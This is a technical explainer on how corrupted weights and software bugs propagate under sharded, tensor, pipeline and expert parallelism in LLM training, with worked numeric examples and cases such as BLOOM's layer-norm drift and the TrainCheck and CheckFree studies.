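FSDP2 doesn't shard buffers, which are stored numbers that the optimizer doesn't train. If a buffer is corrupted on one rank, the all-gather of the weights won't repair it.

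### How a wrong master copy reaches every rank

If the fault changes rank 2's master copy from 0.5 to 1, rank 2 sends 1 to every other rank at the next all-gather. The other 63 ranks receive the wrong value unchanged, apart from rounding, and have no stored value of their own to check it against. Wrong gradients travel through the reduce-scatter and must pass through the optimizer before they can change a weight. Averaging and Adam limit how far they can move the weight in one step.

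In stage 3, this can happen in the middle of a step. If the fault occurs between the two all-gathers, all ranks run the forward pass with 0.5 and the backward pass with 1. In stages 1 and 2, the other ranks keep using their correct working copies until the end of the step. The owner then adds its update to the corrupted master copy and distributes the result.

Rounding hides small errors, at least for a while. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504. If the master copy changes from 0.5 to 0.501, it still rounds to 0.5, so every rank, including the owner, computes with the same value as before. The error remains in the master copy and becomes visible once later updates move the weight to where the corrupted and correct values round differently.

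A rank can also affect weights it doesn't own. Gradient clipping requires the norm of the whole gradient, but each rank has only part of the gradient, so the ranks combine their partial results into one norm that they all use. If one rank's contribution is 1,000 times too large, every rank may shrink its gradients to almost nothing in that step. If the contribution is NaN, it can turn every gradient into NaN. Under replicated data parallelism, the same mistake affects only one machine's weights.

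Newer optimizers create another route for corruption. Adam treats every weight separately, so an owner can update its shard alone. The Muon optimizer works on whole matrices, so in SS-HSDP, owners with only parts of a matrix send them to one rank, which does the calculation and sends back the results. If that rank miscalculates, the owners apply a wrong update to weights they stored correctly.

### How training pulls the weight back

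Full sharding stores only one copy of each parameter, and all the gradients depend on that copy. An error in it therefore doesn't persist as an offset, as an error in one replica does under ordinary data parallelism.

Take the one-weight model again, with best value w∗ and curvature h. Suppose that the owner's master copy is at w∗ when a fault raises it by δ. After the all-gather, all N ranks hold w∗ + δ. Each of them calculates the gradient hδ, so the average is also hδ. With learning rate η, the owner subtracts ηhδ from the weight, which leaves an error of

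δ − ηhδ = (1 − ηh)δ

The next step multiplies the error by the same factor, so after *t* steps it is

(1 − ηh)^t δ

The formula doesn't include the number of GPUs. If ηh is 0.01, the error halves about every 69 steps, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5, and less than 1% of it is left after 459 steps.

In the earlier example with 64 replicas and an offset of 0.64, the healthy replicas settled 0.01 from the best value. Full sharding immediately puts all 64 ranks 0.64 above the best value, but after about 415 steps they are closer to it than those healthy replicas, and they continue to approach it.

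The error is also easier to see in the averaged loss. With h = 1 and a normal loss of 2, as before, the average jumps to about 2.2, compared with 2.003 under replication. After 69 steps, the sharded model's loss has fallen to about 2.05, because the excess loss depends on the square of the error. However, all ranks have the same wrong weight, so no single rank's loss stands out.

These numbers are for plain gradient descent. With Adam, a large error doesn't make the weight return proportionally faster. At 0.0001 per step, the weight needs about 6,400 steps to move back by 0.64.

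The result also assumes that the owner calculates its updates correctly after the fault. A GPU that keeps making errors can push the weight away again. If h is close to zero, the gradients barely pull the weight back. In a real network, other weights would also adapt to the wrong one while it returns, so the model may not end up exactly where it would have without the fault.

Experiments haven't yet tested this difference between replication and sharding. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into matrix multiplications while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but it used a single GPU and left the spread between replicas to future work. Ma and colleagues came closer when they overwrote a defective machine's weights after every step. In a 64-way sharded run, the other ranks similarly keep refreshing a defective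 GPU's working copies of the 63/64 of the weights that they own, but no healthy machine overwrites errors in the 1/64 that the defective GPU owns.

### Why there is nothing left to compare

*Rethinking PyTorch Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) from First Principles* defines full sharding as dividing the parameters across all ranks without replication. Two ranks' shards hold different weights and are supposed to differ, so Adept's method of comparing checksums has no duplicate copies to compare.

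Part of this loss happens in stage 1, although Elsen and colleagues attribute it to stage 3. In stages 1 and 2, each rank has a complete working copy of the parameters, so comparing the copies would reveal one that changed after the all-gather. It wouldn't reveal a miscalculated update, because only the owner calculates the update and all ranks receive the same wrong result.

In stages 1 and 2, if a master copy changes while it is stored, the other ranks still have the previous value in 16 bits until the next all-gather. In bfloat16, that value is within 0.4% of the correct one, so an operator who noticed in time could restore the weight approximately, but not the optimizer state, which has no second copy. Stage 3 normally doesn't allow this recovery because the ranks free their working copies before the update.

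Otherwise, the only correct copy is in a checkpoint from before the fault. Under replication, a healthy replica will probably write the next checkpoint, but under full sharding the checkpoint takes each weight from its only owner, so it always includes whatever error training has not yet corrected. In the example with ηh = 0.01, a checkpoint saved immediately after the fault would contain all of the original error, while one saved 500 steps later would contain less than 1% of it.

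### Hybrid sharding brings back some copies

Zhao and colleagues describe hybrid sharding with a sharding factor F, the number of ranks that one copy of the model is split across. A cluster of W ranks has W/F copies. With 16 GPUs and F = 8, the ranks form two groups of eight, and each weight has two owners, one in each group.

A reduce-scatter within each group first gives each owner its group's gradient sum for its shard, and an all-reduce between the owners of the same shard then combines the groups' sums. Those owners apply the same gradient to their separate master copies. Each group behaves like a single machine in replicated data parallelism.

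If one owner's master copy goes wrong, the next all-gather spreads the error to the other seven GPUs in that owner's group, but not to the second group. Comparing the two owners' shards can now reveal the error, but with only two copies, it doesn't show which one is correct. If the operator can tell which is correct, they can copy it over the wrong one.

Hybrid sharding can do more lasting harm than full sharding if the operator doesn't compare the groups, because the offset between them persists as it does between replicas. With two groups and an offset of 0.64, the faulty group settles 0.32 above the best value and the healthy group 0.32 below it. With eight groups and the same offset, the faulty group settles 0.56 above the best value and the others 0.08 below it. Under full sharding, the error would have faded in both cases.

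The memory needed for the stored state grows in proportion to the number of copies. At 16 bytes per parameter, the figure Rajbhandari and colleagues use, a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs needs 1.9 GB per GPU with full sharding, 3.75 GB with two copies, 15 GB with eight and 120 GB with full replication. Two copies take up a fairly small part of an 80 GB GPU's memory. These figures exclude activations and the temporary copy of the unit in use.

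Engineers often choose hybrid sharding to reduce traffic between machines, and the extra copies are then a side effect. GPUs can exchange data much faster within a machine than between machines, so it helps to keep the frequent all-gathers inside one machine. By Zhao and colleagues' formulas, with eight GPUs per machine, hybrid sharding sends one twelfth as much data between machines as full sharding.

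An operator who wants the speed without the extra memory use can remove the duplicate master copies. NVIDIA's *Megatron-FSDP* does this with Hybrid-FSDP, which keeps the working weights sharded within each group but divides the optimizer state across all the groups. Xiang and colleagues' system has an option that divides the master copies in the same way. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model in eight groups of eight, this reduces the memory from 15 GB to about 5.2 GB per GPU. Each weight then has a single owner again, and a wrong master copy reaches all eight groups after the next update. A hybrid setup therefore may not have a second master copy.

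Even when full copies exist, the software has to detect that one of them is wrong. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a system that recovers a failed replica while the others continue training. It detects failed GPUs by timeout, so a GPU that responds on time with a wrong weight would not trigger a recovery.

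## Tensor parallelism: a wrong slice of a layer

Under tensor parallelism, each GPU keeps its own slice of a layer's weights and sends the other GPUs only the results of its calculations. A wrong weight therefore stays on one GPU, but its effect reaches the whole group before the layer is finished. All the GPUs then hold the same wrong result, so comparing their results doesn't reveal the error.

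### How Megatron splits a layer

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, introduced a widely used way of splitting a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a fixed function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

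Z = GeLU(XA) B

For two GPUs, Megatron cuts A by columns into A₁ and A₂, and B by rows into B₁ and B₂. Both GPUs have the whole input X, and each calculates a partial output:

GPU 0: Z₁ = GeLU(XA₁) B₁
GPU 1: Z₂ = GeLU(XA₂) B₂

An all-reduce then gives both GPUs the sum Z₁ + Z₂, which equals Z.

The order of the cuts matters because of GeLU. A GPU with whole columns of A calculates complete numbers and can apply GeLU to them immediately. If Megatron cut A by rows, each GPU would have only part of every number, and adding the parts after GeLU would give the wrong answer. For the parts 4 and −3, GeLU of the sum is about 0.84, while the sum of the two GeLUs is about 4. The GPUs would therefore need an extra all-reduce to add the parts before GeLU.

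The heads in an attention block work independently, so Megatron gives each GPU some of them. It splits the matrices that feed the heads by columns and the output matrix by rows, and the GPUs again sum their partial outputs once. Each layer therefore has two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. These all-reduces need very fast connections, and Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* advises against spreading a tensor-parallel group across machines unless the network is that fast. The first GPUs a wrong slice affects are therefore usually in the same machine.

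### A wrong weight in a group of two

Suppose each slice is a single weight, the input is 1, and GeLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, which is nearly true for large ones.

| | Weight in A | Weight in B | Partial output | After the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| GPU 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

If a fault changes GPU 0's weight in B from 3 to 5, GPU 0's partial output becomes 5 and both GPUs receive 9. GPU 1 has correct weights and computes correctly, but it starts the next layer with a wrong input.

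Comparing the two GPUs doesn't reveal the error. After the sum, both hold 9. Before it, their partial outputs are 5 and 4, which aren't expected to match because they come from different slices. Only a second calculation with a correct copy of GPU 0's slice and the same input would expose the error. In their experiments on defective machines, Ma and colleagues therefore compared each GPU's partial output, before the sum, with that of its counterpart in a healthy machine.

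In a real layer, how much of the output changes at first depends on whether the wrong weight is in A or B. A wrong weight in B changes one number in each word's output. A wrong weight in A changes one number that A passes to B, and B spreads that error across the whole output. The difference doesn't last long, since the matrices in the next block mix all the numbers again.

The backward pass carries the error to the healthy slices. Suppose the ideal output is 6 and the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient at the output is the output minus 6. This gradient is 1 with correct weights and 3 after the fault. GPU 1 multiplies it by 2, the value that entered B, to get the gradient for its weight in B, which is now 6 instead of 2. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, GPU 1 lowers its correct weight from 2 to 1.4 instead of 1.8, to compensate for the wrong weight on another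 GPU.

Earlier layers receive a wrong gradient too. Each GPU calculates its part of the gradient for the layer's input, and the all-reduce in the backward pass adds the parts. The correct parts are 3 and 4, which add up to 7. After the fault they are 15 and 12, so both GPUs pass 27 back to the previous layer.

### Where another copy of the slice exists

Most runs combine tensor parallelism with data parallelism, so other groups may hold the same slice. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, in 64 groups of eight. With the GPUs numbered from 1 to 512, GPUs 1 to 8 form the first group and together hold one replica. GPUs 1, 9, 17 and so on up to 505 all hold the same slice and average their gradients as ordinary replicas do.

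If GPU 1 stores a wrong weight, the error reaches GPUs 2 to 8 within the same layer. It reaches the other 504 GPUs when the groups average their gradients. For example, GPU 2's slice is correct, but its gradients are wrong, and it averages them with those of GPUs 10, 18 and so on. If the faulty group's gradient is 6 and each of the other 63 groups has 2, the average is about 2.06, which is 3% too high.

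The wrong weight stays on GPU 1. As in replicated data parallelism, averaging gradients doesn't remove the weight's offset, but 63 correct copies remain. An operator can find the error by comparing GPU 1 with GPUs 9 and 17, but not with its neighbours in the same machine.

Sharding across the data-parallel ranks removes these copies, because the 64 GPUs in the same position then divide their slice among themselves. A wrong master copy reaches the other 63 at the next all-gather. The sums within each of the 64 groups then carry its effects to the group's other seven GPUs. Meta's configuration for Llama 3 405B works this way.

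These paths follow from the arithmetic, but there is little experimental data on how errors grow or shrink along them. *LLM-PRISM* injected faults in only one distributed configuration and cautions that a different tensor-parallel or pipeline layout could weaken or amplify a fault.

### Small weights that every GPU copies

Megatron leaves some weights unsplit, including those used in layer normalization. Before each block, layer normalization brings the numbers for each word to a common scale and then multiplies each by a trained weight. These weights take up little memory, and Shoeybi and colleagues found it more efficient for every GPU to keep all of them and repeat the calculation than for one GPU to send out the results. Each GPU also updates its own copies, and the GPUs never exchange the updated values because the same inputs and gradients should produce the same updates everywhere.

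As in replicated data parallelism, nothing forces the GPUs' copies of a layer-norm weight to match. If a fault changes one copy, it stays different from the others. The all-reduce in the backward pass happens before the gradient for these weights is computed, so every copy changes by the same amount.

A fault in the all-reduce can also make the GPUs' copies of the layer-norm weights differ. Suppose the correct sum of 7 changes to 9 on its way to GPU 1, while GPU 0 stores 7. Each GPU adds the sum to a running total that it carries from layer to layer. Later sums are the same on both GPUs, so their totals still differ by 2 at the end of the forward pass. In the backward pass, each GPU uses its totals to calculate gradients for its layer-norm weights, so the two copies receive different updates. The GPUs discard the totals after the step, but the difference in the weights remains.

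The loss may not reveal the difference, because each GPU's slice of the matrices can adapt to its own copy of the layer-norm weights. Suppose the model works best when a layer-norm weight times a matrix weight equals 0.5. On GPU 1 the weights are 1 and 0.5. On GPU 0 the layer-norm weight has drifted to 1.25, and training has lowered the matrix weight to 0.4, so the product is still 0.5. The damage appears when someone merges the slices into one model, which holds only one copy of the layer-norm weight. If they keep GPU 1's value of 1, the product for GPU 0's slice falls to 0.4. If they average the copies, GPU 0's product is 10% too low and GPU 1's is 12.5% too high.

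Sharding across data-parallel ranks divides these small weights only among GPUs with the same tensor-parallel position, so duplicates remain. With 8-way tensor parallelism, each layer-norm weight still has eight owners, one for each position.

### The BLOOM-176B case

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters. The research collaboration BigScience trained it on 384 GPUs from March to July 2022. BigScience states that one copy of the model used 48 GPUs, so the cluster held eight replicas. The run combined tensor and pipeline parallelism with ZeRO, and its optimizer came from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library.

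*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a bug in gradient clipping made the layer-norm weights drift apart during this run. When the software calculates the norm of the whole gradient, it should count the gradient of a duplicated weight only once, by skipping the duplicates on every GPU in the group except the first. It should then shrink the gradients on all of the GPUs. According to slides by Jiang and colleagues, DeepSpeed's optimizer skipped the duplicates in the shrinking step instead. If the norm was twice the threshold, the first GPU halved its layer-norm gradients and the others used theirs at full size.

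An optimizer like Adam would cancel a constant difference in gradient scale. But clipping shrinks the gradients by different factors in different steps, and in many steps not at all, so the copies received different updates. The corrected software shrinks the gradients of every copy. DeepSpeed's *bf16+pipeline parallelism* lists the change "Also clip all tp rank parameters".

The bug affected about 4 million of BLOOM's weights, or 0.002% of the total. BLOOM has 70 layers with two layer normalizations each. Every normalization has a scale and an offset for each of 14,336 numbers.

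The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers discovered the drift after 10 days, while investigating another error. According to Jiang and colleagues, the developers needed nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage. (Elsewhere, the same researchers put diagnosis and repair at 12 days, or at four days after the discovery.) The conflict would otherwise have surfaced only when someone merged the slices into one file, at the end of training or to change the number of GPUs in a group. A restart with the same layout doesn't require a merge, so each GPU can reload its own copy and the drift can survive. But under replicated data parallelism, a restart normally makes all the replicas equal.

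Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model that they trained on computer code, with four tensor-parallel and two data-parallel ranks. They then measured how much merging the weights worsened the loss and the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

| Training steps | Data | Increase in loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Validation | 0.014 (1.14%) | 0.050 (1.43%) |
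| 2,000 | Test | 0.032 (2.74%) | 0.107 (3.30%) |
| 4,000 | Validation | 0.033 (3.05%) | 0.099 (3.36%) |
| 4,000 | Test | 0.047 (4.67%) | 0.131 (4.79%) |

The harm grew with training, though two points from one small model can't show how much BLOOM would have lost after months.

BLOOM's hardware worked correctly, so the case doesn't show how often GPU faults make the copies diverge or by how much. It does show that nothing in the training step resynchronizes the copies, so errors from a GPU that miscalculates its layer-norm updates would also go uncorrected. A hardware fault would probably affect one GPU, while the bug affected every GPU except the first in each group. A wrong slice of a large matrix would be harder to notice than BLOOM's drift, because merging puts each slice in its own place, which leaves no conflicting copies to reveal the error.

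### TrainCheck's consistency rule

Jiang and colleagues built a tool called TrainCheck that could have detected the BLOOM bug almost immediately. It records what happens in training programs that work correctly, infers rules from the records, and checks whether another run breaks them.

For BLOOM, the useful rule is that copies of the same weight should be equal. But most pairs of weights in a model differ. Jiang and colleagues found 38 unequal pairs in the records for every equal pair, so a method that keeps only rules that usually hold would have discarded this one. TrainCheck instead searches for conditions that separate the equal pairs from the others. It found that two weights match if they have the same name, are on different tensor-parallel ranks, and are labeled as undivided. It needed only a run on two GPUs to find these conditions.

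In the reproduction, the faulty clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. It detected 18 of the 20 real errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced, while methods that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm detected two. When TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six programs, fewer than 2% of the rules raised false alarms on programs without known bugs.

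TrainCheck compares hashes, so it can show that two copies differ but not by how much or which one is correct. Within a tensor-parallel group, the rule also covers only the undivided weights, which make up less than 1% of the model. It can't detect a wrong slice of a matrix there because the slice has no duplicate in the group. TrainCheck can apply a similar rule across data-parallel replicas, which would detect a wrong slice as long as the run doesn't also shard its weights across those replicas.

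### Sequence parallelism changes where the sums go

BLOOM's developers didn't use sequence parallelism, which appeared too late for their run. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) introduced this version of sequence parallelism to save memory. Each GPU normalizes only some of the words in a text, instead of all of them as in ordinary tensor parallelism.

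A reduce-scatter replaces the all-reduce after each block and gives each GPU the sums for its own words. The GPU normalizes them, and an all-gather sends the results to the whole group for the next matrix multiplication. In the two-GPU example, if GPU 0 handles the word with the wrong sum, only GPU 0 receives the 9. The all-gather then sends the normalized result to GPU 1, so the error still reaches both GPUs before the next block.

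However, sequence parallelism makes a fault in the normalization itself harder to detect. In ordinary tensor parallelism, if GPU 0 normalizes a word incorrectly, its result differs from GPU 1's. With sequence parallelism, only GPU 0 normalizes that word, and the all-gather copies the wrong result to every GPU.

A drifted layer-norm copy affects only the words that its GPU normalizes, but every slice processes those words. Each slice now receives words from every copy, so it can't adapt to a single copy as it could in BLOOM.

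The gradients for these small weights also need an extra sum, because each GPU calculates them only from its own words. Without that sum, the copies would receive different gradients and drift apart. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding such errors, reports 14 silent bugs in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, including missing all-reduces that left GPUs with partial sums.

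*Plumbline* (2026) reports the opposite mistake in DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 8-way tensor parallelism. The software summed the gradients for some small normalization weights in the attention block twice, so those weights received eight times their correct gradient. The loss still fell. An all-reduce gives every GPU the same result, so all eight copies would stay equal and a consistency check would not detect the error.

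## Pipeline and expert parallelism: a wrong group of layers or a wrong expert

Under pipeline parallelism, each stage stores complete layers that no other stage has. A wrong weight stays in its stage, but within one step it distorts the activations of every later stage and the gradients of every earlier one. Under expert parallelism, a wrong expert at first affects only the tokens that the model sends to it.

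### Stages, microbatches and schedules

A model with 32 layers might be split into four stages, with layers 1 to 8 on the first GPU, 9 to 16 on the second, and so on. If the whole batch moved through the stages together, only one GPU would work at a time. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) cuts each batch into microbatches, so that stage 1 can start the second microbatch while stage 2 works on the first. After the forward passes, the backward passes run through the stages in reverse order. Each stage adds up its gradients and updates its weights once, after the last microbatch. With K stages and M microbatches, a GPU is idle for (K − 1)/(M + K − 1) of the time. With four stages, that is 43% for four microbatches and 16% for 16.

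GPipe finishes all the forward passes before it starts the backward passes, so each stage must store data for every microbatch. *PipeDream* (2018) introduced a schedule called one-forward-one-backward. Once the first microbatch's backward pass reaches a stage, the stage alternates between a forward pass for one microbatch and a backward pass for another, so it can free the stored data sooner.

The pipeline schedule affects how much of the current step a fault can damage. Suppose stage 2 of four has run the forward pass for five of eight microbatches when one of its weights changes. The other three microbatches use the wrong weight in their forward pass under either schedule, GPipe or one-forward-one-backward. Under GPipe, all eight also use it in their backward pass. Under one-forward-one-backward, the first two have already finished their backward pass through the stage, so the wrong weight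 affects only the other six. From the next step on, it affects every microbatch under both schedules.

The original PipeDream updated its weights without waiting for the pipeline to empty. Each stage kept several versions of its weights so that a batch could use the same version for its forward and backward passes. A fault in the newest version would leave the older ones correct, but the stage would soon delete them and base its next update on the faulty version. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the more common arrangement for language models, in which the pipeline empties before each update, so each stage needs only one version.

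### How a wrong stage affects the others

Let x₀ be the input and let stage *k* calculate xₖ from xₖ₋₁ with its weights wₖ. A model with four stages is then a chain of functions:

x₄ = F₄(F₃(F₂(F₁(x₀))))

Let gₖ be the gradient of the loss with respect to xₖ. By the chain rule, stage *k* calculates two gradients in the backward pass:

for its own weights: (∂Fₖ/∂wₖ)ᵀ gₖ
for the previous stage: gₖ₋₁ = (∂Fₖ/∂xₖ₋₁)ᵀ gₖ

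If w₂ is wrong, stage 1 still produces the correct x₁, but x₂, x₃ and x₄ are wrong. Stages 3 and 4 have correct weights but calculate wrong gradients for them because their inputs are wrong. Stage 1 has the right input, but the gradient it receives is wrong because it comes from a wrong prediction and has passed through the wrong w₂.

In this example, two pipelines, A and B, have four GPUs each. Each stage multiplies its input by a single weight. All the weights are 1, the input is 1, the target is 0.5, and the loss is half the squared error. A fault then changes the weight on GPU A2, the second stage of pipeline A, from 1 to 1.5.

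In pipeline B, the output is 1, the error is 0.5, and every weight has a gradient of 0.5. In pipeline A, the output is 1.5 and the error is 1. The gradient is 1 on GPU A2, which holds the wrong weight, and 1.5 on the other three GPUs. Stage 1 receives an error that has been multiplied by the wrong weight, and stages 3 and 4 multiply the error by a wrong activation. With replicated weights, the two pipelines average their gradients, which gives 0.75 for stage 2 and 1 for the other stages. If the pipelines shard their weights instead and A2 owns the wrong one, B2 also computes with 1.5, and both pipelines have the wrong gradients.

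With a learning rate of 0.1, the GPUs have these weights after one step:

| | No fault, A and B | Replicated, A | Replicated, B | Sharded, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Stage 2 | 0.95 | 1.425 | 0.925 | 1.4 |
| Stage 3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Stage 4 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Under replication, B2 never received the wrong weight, but its own weight moved 50% further than it should have, and the weights in the other stages moved twice as far as they should have. The offset of 0.5 between A2 and B2 persists. After three more steps, pipeline A's output is 0.77 and pipeline B's is 0.49. Pipeline B, the healthy one, now undershoots the target because its stages have partly adapted to the fault in pipeline A.

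Under sharding, both pipelines reach the target of 0.5, but the wrong weight in stage 2 ends at about 1.33 and the other three at about 0.72. Without the fault, all four would have ended at 0.84. The other stages make part of the correction, so the gradient falls to zero before the wrong weight returns to 0.84.

According to Arfeen and colleagues, one replica of a large model is spread across 128 to about 2,000 GPUs. A single wrong weight affects the activations or gradients on nearly all of those GPUs within a step.

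### What weakens or hides the error

Real layers add their results to a running total through a residual connection. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, write a layer as I + f, where I passes the input on unchanged and f is what the layer adds. If the total is 10 and a faulty layer adds 1 instead of 0.5, the layer's result is twice what it should be, but the new total is less than 5% too high. The gradient can also bypass the faulty layer, so earlier stages receive a partly correct gradient. However, the same connection carries the extra 0.5 to the last stage unless a later layer cancels it.

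Normalization can remove an error or make it worse. A common version divides the numbers for each word by their root mean square. If a fault doubles all of them, the division cancels the doubling. But if the numbers are 1, −1, 1 and −1 and a fault turns the first into 1,000, normalization changes them to about 2, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. The wrong number is now a reasonable size, but the correct ones are close to zero.

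*TTrace* measured how an error fades through a 128-layer model. A bug in the tensor-parallel code selected the wrong entries in the first layer, the word embedding. The error was large in the first few layers, but the correct layers after them removed much of it. These layers had not learned to compensate for the error, because the measurement covered a single training step. In a longer run with the same bug, the loss took 4,000 steps to deviate by 3%.

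Zheng and colleagues altered 10% of the values in a training run, by 1% in one test and 10% in another. The loss initially differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Activations show an error much earlier than the loss does, so the researchers' diagnostic tool compares hashes of the data that pipeline stages send each other.

### Experiments that replace a whole stage

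A lost stage is an extreme test of whether neighbouring layers can compensate. Blagoev and colleagues trained language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and deleted entire stages at random, with a probability of 5%, 10% or 16% per hour. They assumed no other GPU had a copy of the deleted stage. Their method, CheckFree, fills the empty stage with a weighted average of the stages before and after it, and training continues.

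In a 500-million-parameter model, replacing a stage's weights with random ones gave the worst results. Copying the previous stage's weights was much better, and averaging those of both neighbours was better still. The best method weighted the average towards the neighbour with the larger gradients, on the theory that it had more left to learn.

CheckFree can't replace the first or last stage, which has only one neighbour and a more specialized function. CheckFree+, a variant, swaps the order of the first two stages, and of the last two, for half the microbatches. Stages 1 and 2 learn to perform each other's function, so either can replace the other. Neither method can recover two adjacent stages that fail together.

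Dividing the reported training times by the time per step shows how much extra training the 500-million-parameter model needed to reach the same loss:

| Failure rate per hour | No weights lost | CheckFree | CheckFree+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 steps | 14,500 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 steps | 16,000 | 14,500 |
| 16% | 10,000 steps | 22,000 | 18,000 |

The model recovered from repeated losses, but it needed 40% to 120% more steps. Swapping the stages also slows training slightly, which accounts for part of the slowdown with CheckFree+. After a fixed 30,000 steps at the highest failure rate, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity on web text of 17.6 with CheckFree and 17.1 with CheckFree+, compared with 16.1 without failures.

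If a model can recover from the loss of a whole middle stage, it can probably recover from a few wrong weights of ordinary size there. But a corrupted stage is more like a stage filled with random weights than one filled with the average of its neighbours, and random weights did worst. The experiments also used working hardware and replacement weights of ordinary size, so they don't show what happens if a weight becomes 10³⁸ or if the GPU keeps making errors.

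### Shared embeddings on the first and last stage

The first layer of a language model looks up each word in the input embedding, a matrix with one row of numbers per word. The last layer uses a matrix of the same shape to score every word as a candidate for the next one. Some models use a single matrix for both. When such a model is split into a pipeline, the first and last stages both need the matrix, so each stores a copy.

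Megatron makes the two copies equal at the start. During training, an all-reduce combines only their gradients, so both copies receive the same update, according to a comment in a version of the code hosted by ORNL, a US national laboratory. NVIDIA's *core.distributed.finalize_model_grads* describes this as keeping the parameters in sync, but if a fault changes one copy, the difference persists, as it would between two replicas.

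A wrong row in the input copy matters only when its word appears in the text. A wrong row in the output copy can do much more harm because it changes the word's score at every position, so even a rare word could become a frequent wrong prediction.

As with BLOOM's layer-norm weights, each end of the pipeline can adapt to its own copy of the embeddings, which hides the difference until someone merges the two. A software bug can also make the copies differ. *TTrace* lists a Megatron bug that did this when a run also used ZeRO, because the communication happened in the wrong order.

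### How a wrong expert affects other words

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts take the place of the feed-forward block in most layers. A small matrix called the router scores the experts for each word and selects those with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the selected experts:

y = π₁ E₁(x) + π₂ E₂(x) + …

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, and πᵢ is the weight of that output in the sum. The router calculates πᵢ from the scores. Under expert parallelism, each GPU works on its own examples, as NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package* describes. The GPUs send each word's activations to the GPUs that have the selected experts and then collect the results.

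Suppose a layer has 64 experts and the router sends each word to two of them, using all 64 equally. Each expert then processes one word in 32, so a wrong expert leaves about 97% of the words unaffected in that layer. The next attention block spreads the error because it lets each word draw on earlier ones. In a text of 100 words, the chance that none of them went to the wrong expert is about 4%.

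The router can learn to avoid a wrong expert. If the expert's output increases the loss, the gradient lowers πᵢ, and the router sends that expert fewer words. This protects the model's output but slows the expert's recovery, since an expert learns only from the words it processes. *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training* (2025) explains that a complete gradient for the router would require the output of every expert for every word, defeating the purpose of using only a few. Ordinary training therefore gives the router no direct signal that an expert it no longer selects would now be useful.

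Load balancing would send tokens back to a wrong expert that had become underused. Many systems add a bias to the scores of underused experts so that every expert gets enough tokens. The added tokens would give the wrong expert more training, but its errors would also affect more tokens. Megatron calculates this bias from token counts summed across the GPUs, so if one GPU miscounts, every GPU applies the same wrong bias.

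### How a wrong router affects healthy experts

In most layers, a small error in a weight produces a small error in the output. In a router, a small error can have a large effect because it can change which expert processes a word. If expert A scores 2.00 and expert B scores 1.99, adding 0.02 to B's score sends the word to B instead of A. Training on that word then updates B's weights instead of A's, so the fault affects training on healthy GPUs even though their experts had correct weights.

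When the router is replicated, each GPU uses its own copy, so a corrupted copy misdirects only that GPU's tokens. With full sharding, every GPU receives the same corrupted router, so the same routing errors occur on all of them.

SemanticDiff's *Fix wrong gradients for all non-expert parameters in expert-parallel training* documents a bug in the Transformers library that shows how far a router error travels backward. Each GPU calculated the router's gradient only for the experts it stored, and the library never summed these partial gradients. When the developers compared one batch's gradients in a 7-billion-parameter model with those from a single GPU, only 3 of the 179 parameter tensors matched. These were in the last layer's experts and the final normalization, which the backward pass reaches before it crosses a block of experts. The errors in the other tensors were 0.3 to 2.5 times the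 size of the correct values. After the fix, all 179 matched.

Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, four made their first errors in an operation specific to mixture-of-experts layers, the same number as in ordinary matrix multiplication. In one production run, a GPU corrupted the data that assigns words to experts, so the number of words no longer matched the space reserved for them and the run crashed. Developers could easily have mistaken the crash for a software bug, but it at least stopped the training.

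### Experiments on lost and outdated experts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviveMoE*, removed experts from DeepSeek V3, a finished model with 671 billion parameters, and let the router choose the next-best ones. They removed either the experts that each test used most or experts at regular intervals. The average scores on ten tests were:

| Share of experts removed | Most-used experts | Regular intervals |
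|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| 1/32 | 68.1% | 67.9% |
| 1/8 | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| 1/4 | 62.5% | 64.1% |
| 1/2 | 54.2% | 63.1% |

Losing one expert in 32 made almost no difference, so the remaining experts can compensate for a few missing ones. Losing the most-used half did the most damage in mathematics, where the score on a set of school problems fell from 64% to 11%. In this test, the router excluded the missing experts. A silent fault would be more harmful because the router can still select the corrupted expert, whose wrong output is then added to the sum.

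Restoring some experts from older checkpoints can do lasting harm to a training run. *MoC-System* (2024) makes checkpoints smaller by saving only some of the experts in each one. After a crash, the other experts return to older versions and lose the updates made since. *Sparse Checkpointing for Fast and Reliable MoE Training* (2024), which presents a competing system, tested this method by interrupting a 10,000-step run four times. The loss jumped after each of the first two interruptions. The run then began saving every expert, and the jumps stopped, but it never caught up with a run without faults. The outdated experts had valid weights from earlier in the same run, so the harm came from the missing updates alone.

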